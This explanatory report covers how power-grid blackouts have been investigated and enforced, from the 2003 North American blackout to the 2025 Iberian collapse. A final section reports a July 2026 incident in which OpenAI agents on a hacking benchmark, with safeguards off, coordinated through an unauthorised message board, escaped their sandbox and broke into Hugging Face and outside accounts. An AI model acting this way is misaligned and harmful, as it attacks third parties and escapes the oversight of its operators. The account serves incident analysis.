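Both standards let the requesting body extend the delivery deadline. They also require common file formats and naming rules, which should spare investigators some of the sorting they had to do in 2003. A company that discovers a broken recorder has 90 days to fix it or submit a repair plan.

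A tolerance of two milliseconds means two compliant clocks can differ by up to four. That is accurate enough for most trips, since even a fast relay may take tens of milliseconds to act. The looser limit for individual inverter units is a weakness, because the clocks on two units in the same solar farm could differ by a fifth of a second, and investigators might not be able to tell which unit tripped first. EPRI (2024), a research institute for the electricity industry, notes that PRC-028 acknowledges that sending a clock signal around a plant is difficult.

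Ten days is also a short time in a large investigation. If the same limit had applied in August 2003, companies could have deleted their recordings of the blackout after 23 August. NERC's main request for data on 22 August would have arrived just in time, and the one on 26 August would have been too late. The notice on 17 August to keep everything would have been essential. Cummings advises sending such notices across the whole interconnected grid, even if investigators later collect data mainly from the worst-hit area. In the 2007 disturbance, for example, most of the generators that tripped were in Indiana and Illinois, but a few in New York City also tripped or cut their output because their controls were sensitive to small changes in frequency. The same New York generators had tripped in 2003, and nobody had been able to explain why.

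Many solar and wind plants don't yet have to meet the new recording requirements. PRC-028-1 took effect in April 2025, but *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026) lists later deadlines for existing plants. Owners of plants that were running when the standard took effect and count as part of the main high-voltage system must bring half of them into compliance by the end of 2028 and the rest by 1 January 2030. Smaller plants that were running by mid-May 2026 also have until 1 January 2030.

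## Who could make utilities hand over records and carry out the fixes?

NERC can now require a transmission company to install synchronised recorders and deliver their data within 30 days. It had no such power in 2003, and acknowledged in its final report on that year's blackout that it had no legal authority to enforce its own reliability rules. The investigators got their records through the powers of a US government department, the companies' consent and a lot of political pressure. They then had to get dozens of organisations to act on their findings.

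### What the Task Force could demand

The US Department of Energy had the legal powers under two 1974 laws, the Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act and the Federal Energy Administration Act. According to the Task Force, these laws let the department inspect energy facilities and business premises, copy records, take samples of fuel stocks and question anyone it thought necessary. The powers' stated purpose was to help the government form energy policy, but they were broad enough to cover a blackout.

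In Canada the same Task Force was legally only an advisory body. It could not summon witnesses, compel evidence or search premises, so a company in Ontario could have refused to take part, though Hydro One did supply its recordings.

Companies in the United States knew that the department could use these powers, so it is hard to say how voluntary their cooperation was. Congress was also examining the blackout. NERC's list of documents shows that within three weeks of the blackout its president, Michehl Gent, had testified to a House committee and NERC had answered written questions from the committee's two leading members. A Senate committee held a hearing in November.

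The federal regulator, FERC, could also put pressure on individual companies. On 24 December 2003 it ordered FirstEnergy to pay for an independent study of the grid where the blackout had started, and gave it 120 days, according to FERC's *Power Blackout*. FirstEnergy submitted the study on the last day, 22 April 2004.

### A plan for the next inquiry

The Task Force did not want the next group of investigators to have to improvise. In Recommendation 14 it asked the US, Canadian and Mexican governments to agree on a standing framework with NERC's help. The agreement was to settle:

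- when an event is serious enough to investigate
- who should sit on the task force in charge, which would be international if the event had affected more than one country
- how the inquiry would work with states, provinces and NERC
- which agencies would issue orders to preserve records, supply data by a deadline and make control-room staff available for interviews
- how investigators should treat confidential data
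- what kinds of expertise they were likely to need.

In 2003, NERC sent out orders without legal authority. Under the fourth item, a named agency would have issued such orders in the next inquiry. In Recommendation 11, the Task Force also asked regulators to make companies collect and report the data that investigators might need. Some of the data investigators wanted in 2003 had never existed, and some companies had used incompatible definitions and formats.

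The governments did less than this. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006) says that NERC had adopted its own procedures for investigating blackouts, Canada's natural resources department had drafted an emergency plan, and the US Department of Energy had reviewed the 2003 inquiry for lessons. The Department of Energy assumed that NERC would investigate nearly all disturbances by itself, and that governments would join in only if the president or the prime minister thought an event was serious enough. Its review gave examples of steps governments might then consider in the first few days. None of these measures gave a future inquiry the power to compel evidence in Canada.

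### What Congress changed in 2005

Members of Congress had been drafting bills for mandatory reliability standards since at least 1998. The blackout gave them the political support they needed, and President Bush signed the Energy Policy Act on 8 August 2005. The act added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, the main federal law on electricity. Under this section, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation*, a rule becomes binding and enforceable as follows:

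1. FERC certifies one organisation to write and enforce standards for the whole country. It chose NERC in July 2006.
2. NERC drafts a standard, takes public comments and files the result with FERC.
3. FERC approves the standard or sends it back. It can also order NERC to write one on a particular subject.
4. Every user, owner and operator of the high-voltage system must then comply.
5. If NERC finds a violation, after giving the company notice and a chance to be heard, it can impose a penalty. The penalty can take effect 31 days after NERC files it with FERC, which may confirm, change or cancel it.

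The first 83 standards became enforceable in June 2007, almost four years after the blackout.

The act set a maximum penalty of $1 million for each day a violation continued, as set out in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement of certain provisions*. Inflation adjustments have since raised the maximum to more than $1.5 million. A penalty must be reasonably proportionate to the violation, and whoever sets it must consider the company's efforts to fix the problem. FERC can also impose penalties itself, and it can act when a company is about to break a standard.

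The act also made NERC less dependent on the industry. In 2003, NERC's annual budget of $13 million came from the regional councils, which collected dues from the companies they oversaw. The Task Force thought this made it difficult for NERC to act forcefully. Under the act, the certified organisation must be independent of the companies and share its costs fairly among the people and businesses that use electricity.

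FERC and NERC have different powers to investigate. FERC can subpoena people to testify or produce documents, and can ask a court to enforce the subpoena. This power comes from section 307 of the Federal Power Act, which is much older than section 215. It became more useful after 2005 because breaking a reliability standard had become a violation of federal law that FERC could investigate.

NERC is not a government agency and has no subpoena power. It relies on requests for data, which FERC's regulations oblige companies to answer. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization* (2006) requires every user, owner and operator of the high-voltage system to register with NERC and to provide the information that NERC, the regional body and FERC need to apply the law. A company that refuses a proper request from NERC therefore breaks a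 federal rule, and FERC can penalise it. Registration would also have helped in 2003, when the investigators struggled to get answers from power station owners.

Section 215 does not cover local distribution, Alaska or Hawaii, and neither FERC nor NERC can use it to order a company to build a new line or power station. It does not apply in Canada, where each province makes its own arrangements. By 2006 NERC's standards were already mandatory in Ontario, New Brunswick and Alberta, but Saskatchewan still needed legislation.

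### Forty-six recommendations

The Task Force made 46 recommendations. Fourteen dealt with laws and institutions and were mostly addressed to Congress, FERC, the Department of Energy and the Canadian authorities. Seventeen supported and extended instructions NERC had already given the industry. Another 13 covered physical and computer security, and the last two were addressed to Canada's nuclear regulator.

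The most specific corrective actions were for the organisations closest to the start of the blackout. NERC's board had ordered most of them on 10 February 2004, two months before the Task Force's final report. FirstEnergy, MISO and PJM had to show their plans to NERC's technical committees in March, get the board's approval by 2 April and certify that they had finished by 30 June, before the hottest weeks of the summer. The Task Force added further requirements, including several for ECAR, the regional reliability council whose area included Ohio.

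| Organisation | Deadline in 2004 | Main corrective actions |
|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy | 30 June | Be able to cut demand around Cleveland and Akron by 1,500 megawatts within ten minutes; set minimum voltages; fix the alarm software; check every ten minutes whether the grid could withstand another loss; write an emergency plan; give control-room staff five days of emergency training |
| MISO | 30 June | Give control-room staff a live view of lines and generators; make its analysis programs run reliably at least every ten minutes; check that it had the authority to direct its members in an emergency |
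| PJM | 30 June | Improve communication with its neighbours; standardise key terms; hold joint drills with MISO |
| ECAR | 14 August | Review its computer models; check its members' data against their real equipment |
| All other coordinators, councils, control areas and transmission companies | 30 June | Review the same actions and correct any similar weaknesses |

The Task Force often asked for outsiders to be involved. For example, FirstEnergy had to invite neighbouring companies to help write its emergency plan, and MISO had to approve any change to the 1,500-megawatt figure. Computer staff at FirstEnergy and MISO now had to get the control room's consent before doing anything that affected the monitoring programs. In 2003 FirstEnergy's computer staff had restarted failed equipment without telling the control room what was wrong or checking that the alarms worked.

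### What the companies had done by 2006

The companies at the centre of the inquiry did most of what NERC and the Task Force had asked. FirstEnergy installed a fix for its alarm software in autumn 2003 and replaced the whole control system in May 2004. It held a joint drill with MISO and ECAR that June. NERC sent a team to verify the work, and a training exercise impressed the team when it returned a year later. General Electric, which had supplied the faulty software, sent a warning and a fix to more than 100 other customers.

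There were some exceptions. FirstEnergy could not test some large generators to their limits because the tests might have pushed voltages out of range. The Task Force also wanted FirstEnergy to check its entire service area, in all states, for similar weaknesses. FirstEnergy replied that PJM was responsible for assessing the parts inside PJM's territory, and the Task Force accepted this after PJM did its own evaluation.

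ECAR took much longer. It finished reviewing its models two days late, but its auditors didn't start visiting members to check their data until September 2004, after the deadline. ECAR's successor, ReliabilityFirst, took over the unfinished work in 2006 and still had no completion date for part of it. The Task Force conceded that the original deadline had been unrealistic for some of the actions.

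The Task Force split many of its recommendations into parts so it could track them. In 2006, 10 of the 24 parts in the first group were unfinished. In the second group, companies and officials had completed 34 of the 58 parts. Another 13 still needed regulators to approve a standard, and 11 were incomplete for other reasons.

These figures are probably generous. The Task Force counted a recommendation that required continuing work as implemented if there was substantial progress, a plan and timeline for the rest, and continuing oversight. It also relied on NERC for much of its account of NERC's own progress.

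The records on trees and audits are less encouraging. Trees had caused the first failures of FirstEnergy's big lines, yet the regional councils reported that trees were still touching live high-voltage lines in many areas in 2004 and 2005. In 2004 NERC audited 61 control areas and six reliability coordinators and made 643 recommendations. The Task Force could confirm action on at least 259, or about 40%.

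So NERC could get results without penalties when it gave a few named companies specific tasks and a deadline, then sent people to check. These companies were also under intense public scrutiny. Progress was slower on work that hundreds of companies had to keep doing every year, such as cutting trees.

### Forgotten advice

The history of earlier blackouts is a stronger argument for compulsion. Experts had investigated every major North American blackout since 1965 and recommended improvements, yet the Task Force found that several causes of the 2003 blackout were strikingly similar to those of earlier ones. They included trees touching lines, poorly trained staff and control room operators who could not see what was happening on the grid. NERC admitted that it and some of its regions had no systematic way to track whether companies had followed the earlier advice.

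NERC did not know which companies were breaking its rules, because the regional councils that monitored compliance withheld details about individual violators, citing confidentiality. As a result, its compliance programme was only as effective as the weakest council.

Under the 2005 act, FERC and NERC can penalize a company only for breaking an approved standard, so recommendations not backed by a standard were still voluntary. The Texas power failures of 2011 and 2021 are the clearest example.

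In early February 2011 a severe cold spell hit the Southwest, and 210 generating units in the main Texas grid shut down, lost output or failed to start. The grid's control room had to cut off 4,000 megawatts of demand, which affected about 3.2 million customers. FERC and NERC staff investigated together and published the *Report on Outages and Curtailments During the Southwest Cold Weather Event of February 1–5, 2011* that August. They recommended that power station owners prepare for each winter by insulating and heating exposed equipment, checking what temperatures their plants could withstand and training their staff.

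After an earlier freeze, in December 1989, Texas's utility regulator had recommended better winter preparation but did not require it. The 2011 investigators found that companies had let their preparations lapse over the years and that many of the generators that failed in 1989 had failed again. NERC still responded to the 2011 report mainly with a voluntary guideline on preparing for winter.

Ten years later the failures were far worse. In February 2021 more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some of them for days, and more than 200 people died during the cold spell. At the worst point the control room had cut off 20,000 megawatts, five times as much as in 2011. FERC, NERC and the regional bodies found in *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central United States* (2021) that 1,045 generating units across Texas and neighbouring regions had failed in some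 way. Frozen equipment caused 44% of the outages and reductions in output, and problems with fuel supply, mostly natural gas, caused another 31%. Dozens of units still had no plan for winter.

The 2021 storm was colder and lasted longer than the one in 2011, so some plants might have failed even if their owners had followed all the advice. But 81% of the outages due to freezing happened at temperatures above the minimum the plant was supposed to withstand. Better maintenance and preparation should have prevented many of those.

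Binding rules followed in August 2021, when FERC approved three revised standards that NERC had started to develop after another cold spell in 2018. One of them, EOP-011-2, required owners to have a cold-weather plan for their generators and train staff to use it. It took effect in April 2023, more than 11 years after the 2011 report. A more demanding standard, EOP-012, came out of the 2021 inquiry, and its second version took effect in October 2024. It requires owners to calculate an extreme cold temperature for each site from local weather records since 2000. Unless they can justify an exemption, they must also protect their generators well enough to run at that temperature or have a plan to do so.

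It is too early to say how well the standards work. During severe cold in January 2024, no control room in the affected regions had to cut off customers for lack of generation, and FERC and NERC staff reported that companies were better prepared. But storms differ, and companies had also had several bad winters to learn from. The standards don't cover the gas wells and pipelines that supply many power stations, because section 215 applies only to the electricity system. Texas passed a law in 2021 requiring some gas companies to prepare for winter.

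### The Southwest blackout of September 2011

The Southwest blackout shows how an inquiry can work when the authorities running it can also impose penalties. On 8 September 2011, a technician for the utility Arizona Public Service missed a step while switching equipment at a substation, and a major power line tripped. Power shifted onto other companies' lines and overloaded them. Within 11 minutes, San Diego and parts of Arizona and northern Mexico had lost power, affecting about 2.7 million customers.

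FERC and NERC announced a joint inquiry the next day. Their staff report, *Arizona-Southern California Outages on September 8, 2011* (2012), explained that the region should have been able to withstand the loss of one line but could not, because companies had planned poorly and knew too little about conditions on their neighbours' networks. These problems closely resembled those of 2003. The report made 27 findings, each with a recommendation.

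FERC's enforcement staff and NERC then investigated six organisations for possible violations. All six settled between July 2014 and May 2015. Five of them agreed to penalties that came to about $38 million:

| Organisation | Role | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Western Electricity Coordinating Council | Reliability coordinator | $16 million |
| Imperial Irrigation District | Local utility | $12 million |
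| California Independent System Operator | Ran most of California's grid | $6 million |
| Arizona Public Service | Utility where the first line tripped | $3.25 million |
| Southern California Edison | Utility | $0.65 million |

The sixth was a federal agency, the Western Area Power Administration, which promised improvements but paid no penalty. The technician's employer paid much less than the coordinator that was supposed to watch over the whole region. The settlements let the organisations spend most of the money on making the grid more reliable. Imperial Irrigation District, for example, could spend $9 million of its $12 million this way.

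The public got an explanation in less than eight months, well before any penalties. The threat of penalties did not prevent a useful inquiry, although nobody outside the companies can know whether their staff would have said more without that threat.

### Penalties and candour

Engineers have good reason to be guarded with an investigator who can punish their employer. Lawyers may tell staff to answer only what they are asked, and a company may stop writing frank internal reviews if it expects an enforcement team to read them.

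Fear of legal trouble can also affect what people do during an emergency. Cutting demand early could have contained the 2003 blackout, but control-room staff may hesitate to black out part of a city if someone could sue them or their company. The Task Force therefore asked lawmakers and regulators, in Recommendation 8, to protect anyone who cuts demand in line with approved guidelines. By 2006 FERC had agreed only to consider limits on liability case by case, and the Task Force warned that fear of retaliation could still keep staff from acting in time.

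FERC's rules give companies some protection from publicity. NERC must promptly tell FERC about every reported or suspected violation, including the company's name, but the matter generally stays confidential until the company settles or admits the violation, or NERC files a penalty. If a case involves a cyberattack, the outcome normally stays confidential too. This is better than the arrangement before 2003, when confidentiality kept even NERC from learning who had broken its rules. In a separate NERC programme, companies voluntarily analyse disturbances, and NERC publishes the lessons without naming the companies.

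Promising companies no penalties would not necessarily make them candid. NERC had no power to punish anyone in 2003, and many power station owners still answered late and said little. NERC could not have protected them from lawsuits or competitors.

Voluntary advice has also worked poorly. Texas power companies received clear recommendations after 1989 and again after 2011, but the failures of 2021 were the worst of all. Given that history, the case for penalties is strongest when a company withholds records or fails to carry out a fix. It is weaker when staff quickly report an honest mistake, because punishing them could make the next mistake harder to find.

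EOP-012 makes a similar distinction. If a generator fails because of freezing at a temperature it should have withstood, its owner has to find the cause, write a corrective action plan and check its other generators for the same weakness. An owner that skips these steps violates the standard and can face a penalty, even if the original failure was an accident.

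## What did the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal show about missing records?

When the Iberian grid collapsed on 28 April 2025, Spanish rules already required owners of larger power stations to record every time a protective relay acted and to give the recording to their network company on request. Eleven months later, European investigators still did not know why some of the first generators had tripped, because the owners said they had no recordings.

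### How Europe starts an inquiry

In 2003 a president and a prime minister had to create an inquiry after the lights went out. European law sets one up in advance, through Article 15 of Regulation 2017/1485, which covers the running of high-voltage networks, and a document called the Incident Classification Scale methodology. ENTSO-E describes the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. The incident gets a grade on a scale that runs up to 3, the grade for a blackout.
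2. A grade of 2 or 3 requires an investigation by an expert panel.
3. The panel brings together TSOs, the regional centres that coordinate them, national regulators and ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. Its leaders must come from TSOs that the incident did not directly affect.
4. The panel collects data and publishes a factual report on what happened.
5. It then analyses the causes and publishes a final report with recommendations.

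The panel on the Iberian blackout first met on 12 May 2025, two weeks after the event. It published its factual report on 3 October and its final report on 20 March 2026. According to Red Eléctrica (2026), 30 of the panel's 49 members came from regulators and 19 from network companies and coordination centres. Two of the affected companies, Red Eléctrica and its Portuguese counterpart, REN, each had an expert on the panel, and Spain's energy and competition regulator, CNMC, had three.

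The procedure also covers smaller events. A broken wire set off a cascade of failures in the Czech Republic on 4 July 2025, and a 17-member panel finished investigating it in June 2026, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026).

The grading scale has a weakness, though, as a chapter of the final report shows. The chapter is reproduced on a legal blog, in gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026). Voltage in Spain stayed more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds, but the scale counts high voltage only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. The earlier swings in power and voltage did not count either. The incident got a grade of 3 because the whole system blacked out. A short surge that caused little loss of generation might never trigger an inquiry, even if it had nearly caused a blackout.

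### Eighty-four seconds

This blackout began with excessive voltage rather than the overloaded lines that started the 2003 cascade. Excessive voltage had never caused a blackout in Europe before. Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, the energy that moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields in its equipment without doing useful work. A generator that absorbs reactive power lowers the local voltage. If it disconnects, the voltage rises, and relays may disconnect other generators to protect them. Losing those that were also absorbing reactive power raises the voltage further.

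In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage swung back and forth in two episodes, at 12:03 and 12:19. Control rooms in Spain and France calmed the swings by cutting exports to France, connecting more lines and changing how one cable between the countries operated. These steps also raised the voltage in Spain, though not beyond its limit.

The trips then came quickly. The times and causes below are from the factual report, as summarised in Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*:

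| Time | What the grid lost | Cause known in October 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | 208 megawatts of wind and solar, plus 317 megawatts that may have been rooftop solar | No |
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts behind one transformer in Granada | Yes, a relay reacted to high voltage |
| 12:33:16 | About 725 megawatts of solar in Badajoz, in two groups | No |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | About 930 megawatts or more of wind and solar in five provinces | Only for some trips |

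By 12:33:18 the collapse could no longer be stopped. The Spanish and Portuguese grids fell out of step with the rest of Europe a second later, and the last link to France tripped at 12:33:24. Automatic schemes disconnected customers, the standard response to a power shortage, but CNMC later pointed out that this may have raised the voltage further by reducing the load on the lines.

About 1,250 of the roughly 2,500 megawatts lost before the point of no return came from events with no known cause. Most of the trips in the last row were also unexplained.

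In the final report the panel found no single root cause. ENTSO-E listed several that had combined:

- Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room before generators disconnected.
- Wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they did not respond to changes in voltage.
- Some conventional power stations did not absorb as much reactive power as the rules required, and paid no financial penalty for it.
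- Staff had to connect shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, by hand. About 58% of this capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.
- Many generators had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs.

### Refused, or never recorded

The panel had little trouble getting data from outside Spain, because network companies in Portugal and France collected what it needed and passed it on in time. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) lists the Portuguese contributors, who included the distributor E-Redes and 19 generating companies, among them EDP Produção, Engie and Iberdrola.

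The panel's legal mandate provided for data reported by the affected transmission system operators, but in Spain much of the evidence belonged to the distributors and generating companies that were citing confidentiality. The panel sent Red Eléctrica a letter setting out the legal framework, hoping it would persuade those companies to share their data. In its May letter to the Spanish energy minister, copied to the EU's energy commissioner, ENTSO-E said it would accept the data from Red Eléctrica, the government's own inquiry or the owners themselves.

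By October Red Eléctrica had consent from 33 generating companies and from the distribution businesses of Iberdrola, Endesa and Naturgy. The Catalan news site Ebre Digital reported that eight other companies had not consented, but did not name them. Damian Cortinas, the chair of ENTSO-E's board, said some generators had not authorised the network operators to send their data to the panel.

The distributors' consent did not solve every problem. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a presentation of the panel's findings, says several Spanish distributors and generating companies caused significant difficulties with both data quality and access. Because of the delays, the panel could not keep to its original, more ambitious timetable, but it still published before the legal deadline.

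Other owners said they did not have the fault records. A law or a court can force a company to share a recording only if the company made it and still has it.

By March 2026 the panel could report more, including that many protection settings had diverged from the requirements. But some records were still missing, mainly for generators that had tripped before the final collapse, and the panel could not determine why they had tripped. The owners of those generators all said they had no fault recordings, according to the passage quoted by WattClarity. By then the lack of recordings mattered more than the dispute over confidentiality.

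Many events happened almost together, and some companies' data was not synchronised accurately enough for the panel to put them in order. Even satellite-synchronised readings could be ambiguous. When the first group of plants in Badajoz tripped, a satellite-synchronised PMU measured 435.4 kilovolts, just over the Spanish limit. Because of the way PMUs calculate and time-stamp their readings, that figure may already have included the effect of the trip, so the high voltage could have been a cause of the trip or partly a result of it.

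CNMC's *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) discusses the missing recordings bluntly. A Spanish order of 2020 already required larger generators to record relay operations together with the electrical waveform, and to supply the recordings on request. The operating procedure for real-time measurements imposed penalties only from the third consecutive month of non-compliance. An owner that failed to produce one recording after one blackout faced no penalty under it, though general rules on withholding information still applied. A fault recorder may be needed for only a few seconds in several years, so a penalty for repeated monthly failures gives its owner little reason to check that the recorder works.

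Generators may have been more reluctant to share data because they had to give it to Red Eléctrica, which was publicly disputing with them who was at fault. In June 2025, Red Eléctrica complained that power companies had not provided all the information about the blackout, according to Ara's *Red Eléctrica denounces that the electricity companies have not provided all the information*. The same month, the European industry association Eurelectric accused Red Eléctrica and ENTSO-E of restricting access to data themselves, Rinaldi (2025) reported in *Data access on Spanish blackout is lacking, electricity lobby group finds*. Eurelectric also objected that the panel had no seats for distributors' associations.

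CNMC's presence on the panel could also have deterred companies, because CNMC was running its own investigation and could open penalty cases. A cautious company lawyer might have advised against volunteering anything, despite ENTSO-E's promise of confidentiality. The companies themselves gave confidentiality as their reason.

### Swings and rooftops

Some of the evidence was never recorded. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the grid had too few phasor measurement units (PMUs) to fully reconstruct the swings in the minutes before the blackout. This gap is serious because the steps taken to calm those swings helped push up the voltage.

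Rooftop solar was even harder to see. In Spain, only installations of at least one megawatt have to send real-time measurements to the network companies, and the panels on a typical house have a few thousandths of that capacity. Control room operators see only the net demand of a whole district. Suppose a district uses 50 megawatts and its roofs generate 10, so it draws 40 from the grid. If the panels all shut down, it draws 50. It would also draw 50 if the panels kept running and people switched on another 10 megawatts of appliances, so operators can't tell from the substation's measurements which of the two happened.

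Spain had this problem with the 317 megawatts in the first row of the table. According to CNMC's summary, the government committee's report attributed them to small generators. The European panel was more careful in October, writing that small generators might have disconnected, demand might have risen, or both.

Companies that make solar inverters could help because many modern inverters send data back to their manufacturer. The panel's slides show trips of small units reported by one such company. Manufacturers' data showed that many inverters tripped on high voltage during certain periods that day, according to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*. Inverters could trip even while the high-voltage network was within its voltage limits, because the voltage in a street can differ from the voltage on the main lines.

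This evidence makes the loss of rooftop solar much more plausible, but scaling up from one manufacturer's customers gives only an estimate of the total, because those customers may not be typical of the country. The expert panel wanted a deeper study of small generators, carried out with distributors and manufacturers.

The inverter makers don't run any part of the network, and grid inquiries don't usually ask them for records. But they held records that neither Red Eléctrica nor the distributors had.

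### Who has to fix the gaps

By ECO News' count, the final report contains 22 recommendations. Most concern voltage, protection settings and restarting the grid, but several would improve the evidence available to a future inquiry. The panel cannot enforce them. Red Eléctrica promised to study whether they were practical in Spain, carry out the feasible ones that depended directly on it, and support those that depended on others.

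Spanish authorities have also made proposals. In November 2025 the government issued Royal Decree 997/2025, which told Red Eléctrica to review what equipment and procedures investigators would need. CNMC's recommendations followed in March.

| Proposal | Source | Aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| Install more PMUs and detect swings automatically | European panel | Network companies |
| Standardise data sharing after an incident | European panel | TSOs and distributors |
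| Study how small generators behave | European panel | Distributors and manufacturers |
| Set minimum requirements for synchronised fault and disturbance recorders, and a procedure for sending data after incidents | Royal decree | Red Eléctrica, which reports to CNMC and the energy ministry |
| Penalise owners that fail to keep or supply recordings | CNMC | Power station owners |
| Finish the rules on real-time data and consider a threshold below one megawatt | CNMC | Energy ministry |

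The decree calls for Red Eléctrica to consider recorders that run continuously and take a reading at least every 20 milliseconds. That rate would be enough to follow the slow swings of 28 April, the faster of which repeated about every 1.6 seconds. Capturing what made an individual relay act would still require fault recorders.

The last row shows how slow such work can be. CNMC commented on a draft of the ministry's rules in November 2019, and the rules were still unfinished when the blackout happened. The ministry has also proposed collecting combined data from installers, inverter makers and companies that run data platforms for solar owners. CNMC has reservations because these businesses are not regulated electricity companies and would have to pay for it.

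Concern about small generators also predated the 2025 blackout. On 24 July 2021, a disturbance separated Spain and Portugal from the rest of the European grid. According to ACER, the panel on that incident asked regulators, network companies and the owners of small generators to make sure these generators followed the mandatory security rules, and to monitor whether they did.

### Two readings of one report

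Red Eléctrica's press release on the final report opened with "Red Eléctrica no falló" ("Red Eléctrica did not fail"). The company said the panel had found no breach or conduct on its part that could have caused the blackout. It said generators had disconnected incorrectly at least nine times while voltages on its network were within limits, far more losses than the N-1 criterion requires a grid to survive. It also cited simulations, run by panel members from outside the company, in which the blackout did not happen when conventional power stations absorbed more reactive power.

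The simulations are strong evidence that those power stations mattered. They don't rule out other causes, because when a cascade has several necessary conditions, removing any one of them can prevent the collapse. Red Eléctrica's summary leaves out two of the causes the panel identified, the manual switching of the reactors and the narrow margin below the voltage at which generators disconnected. The panel also declined to assign liability, so its findings could not clear a company of it.

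The claim that the disconnections were incorrect also depends on the missing recordings. An owner could defend a trip if its recorder showed dangerously high voltage at its own terminals, even if the main network was within limits. Without the recording, neither the owner nor Red Eléctrica can show whether the voltage was that high.

The power companies reject most of the blame. Aelec, the association that represents Iberdrola, Endesa and EDP, said that all its members' plants had stayed within the normal ranges. Iberdrola told a parliamentary inquiry that it had handed over everything anyone had asked for, with names and details. A speaker at the same inquiry said that disconnections of generators and customers had multiplied by 4.5 between 2021 and 2023, according to the record of the Congreso de los Diputados, Spain's lower house. The speaker added that high voltage had caused more disconnections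 on 22 April 2025, six days before the blackout. If so, investigators could have learned much from near misses.

Iberdrola and Endesa also sponsored a technical review of the investigations, EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), and commissioned a study from Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren at Comillas university in Madrid. The study used data from the two companies that is not public, so other engineers can't check the conclusions drawn from that data. Sponsorship doesn't make the results wrong, and the companies may have given the panel the same data.

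### Penalties, twenty months on

CNMC began opening penalty cases on 17 April 2026, four weeks after the final report. Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026) reports that the first round included one case against Red Eléctrica and 19 over power plants, involving companies such as Endesa, Naturgy, Iberdrola and Repsol. A week later CNMC (2026) announced more cases, some about conduct on other days that its investigators had found during their work. It stressed that the alleged violations did not in themselves make any company the cause of the blackout. The cases can last nine to eighteen months, depending on how serious the alleged violation is. The companies can respond and propose evidence.

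Because of this separation, CNMC can penalise a power station for breaking a voltage rule without proving that the station helped cause the blackout, which might be impossible with the existing recordings. The cases may therefore never resolve the dispute over what caused it.

On 1 October the European Commission opened a case against Spain for failing to update its plan for responding to electricity crises, due in January, and gave it two months to reply, according to RTVE's *Bruselas abre expediente a España por no actualizar su plan de respuesta* (2026). Later that month CNMC criticised Red Eléctrica's coordination and warned that nobody had ever fully tested the process for restoring supply, according to González (2026) in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*.

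By 3 December CNMC had set the amounts of its first proposed penalties. These were for minor violations, which carry a maximum penalty of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). Only three cases were in the most serious category, including those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). CNMC expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and is leaving Red Eléctrica's until last.

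## How was the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face investigated?

When Spain and Portugal lost power, it was obvious within minutes whose networks had failed. In July 2026, however, Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had broken into its systems but not whose agents they were, and OpenAI had not yet noticed that they were its own.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but many found ways to communicate and to leave their test environment. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board on one of OpenAI's servers. About 700 of them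 took part in the attack.

The attack is only a partial example of a failure across many operators, because all the agents belonged to OpenAI, which kept their transcripts. Other companies also held evidence, however. Hugging Face had traces of the break-in. The agents had also stored files in a customer's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and had taken over a program that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud computing company. By 28 July, OpenAI (2026) had counted four accounts on four outside services that its agents had used without permission during the incident. In a full example, the agents would come from several developers, and each developer would have only its own transcripts.

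### How the two companies found each other

Hugging Face detected the attack with an AI system that sorts its security alerts. It then had AI agents go through its log of the attack, which took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

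OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which wiped the message board, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI already had most of the information it needed to recognise the outage as a near miss.

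On 19 July another alert pointed to unusual activity on the same kind of server. At first OpenAI saw no link to the break-in that Hugging Face had announced three days earlier. Its investigators followed the agents' files to the account at Organization 1, where they found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July. OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk by OpenAI staff.

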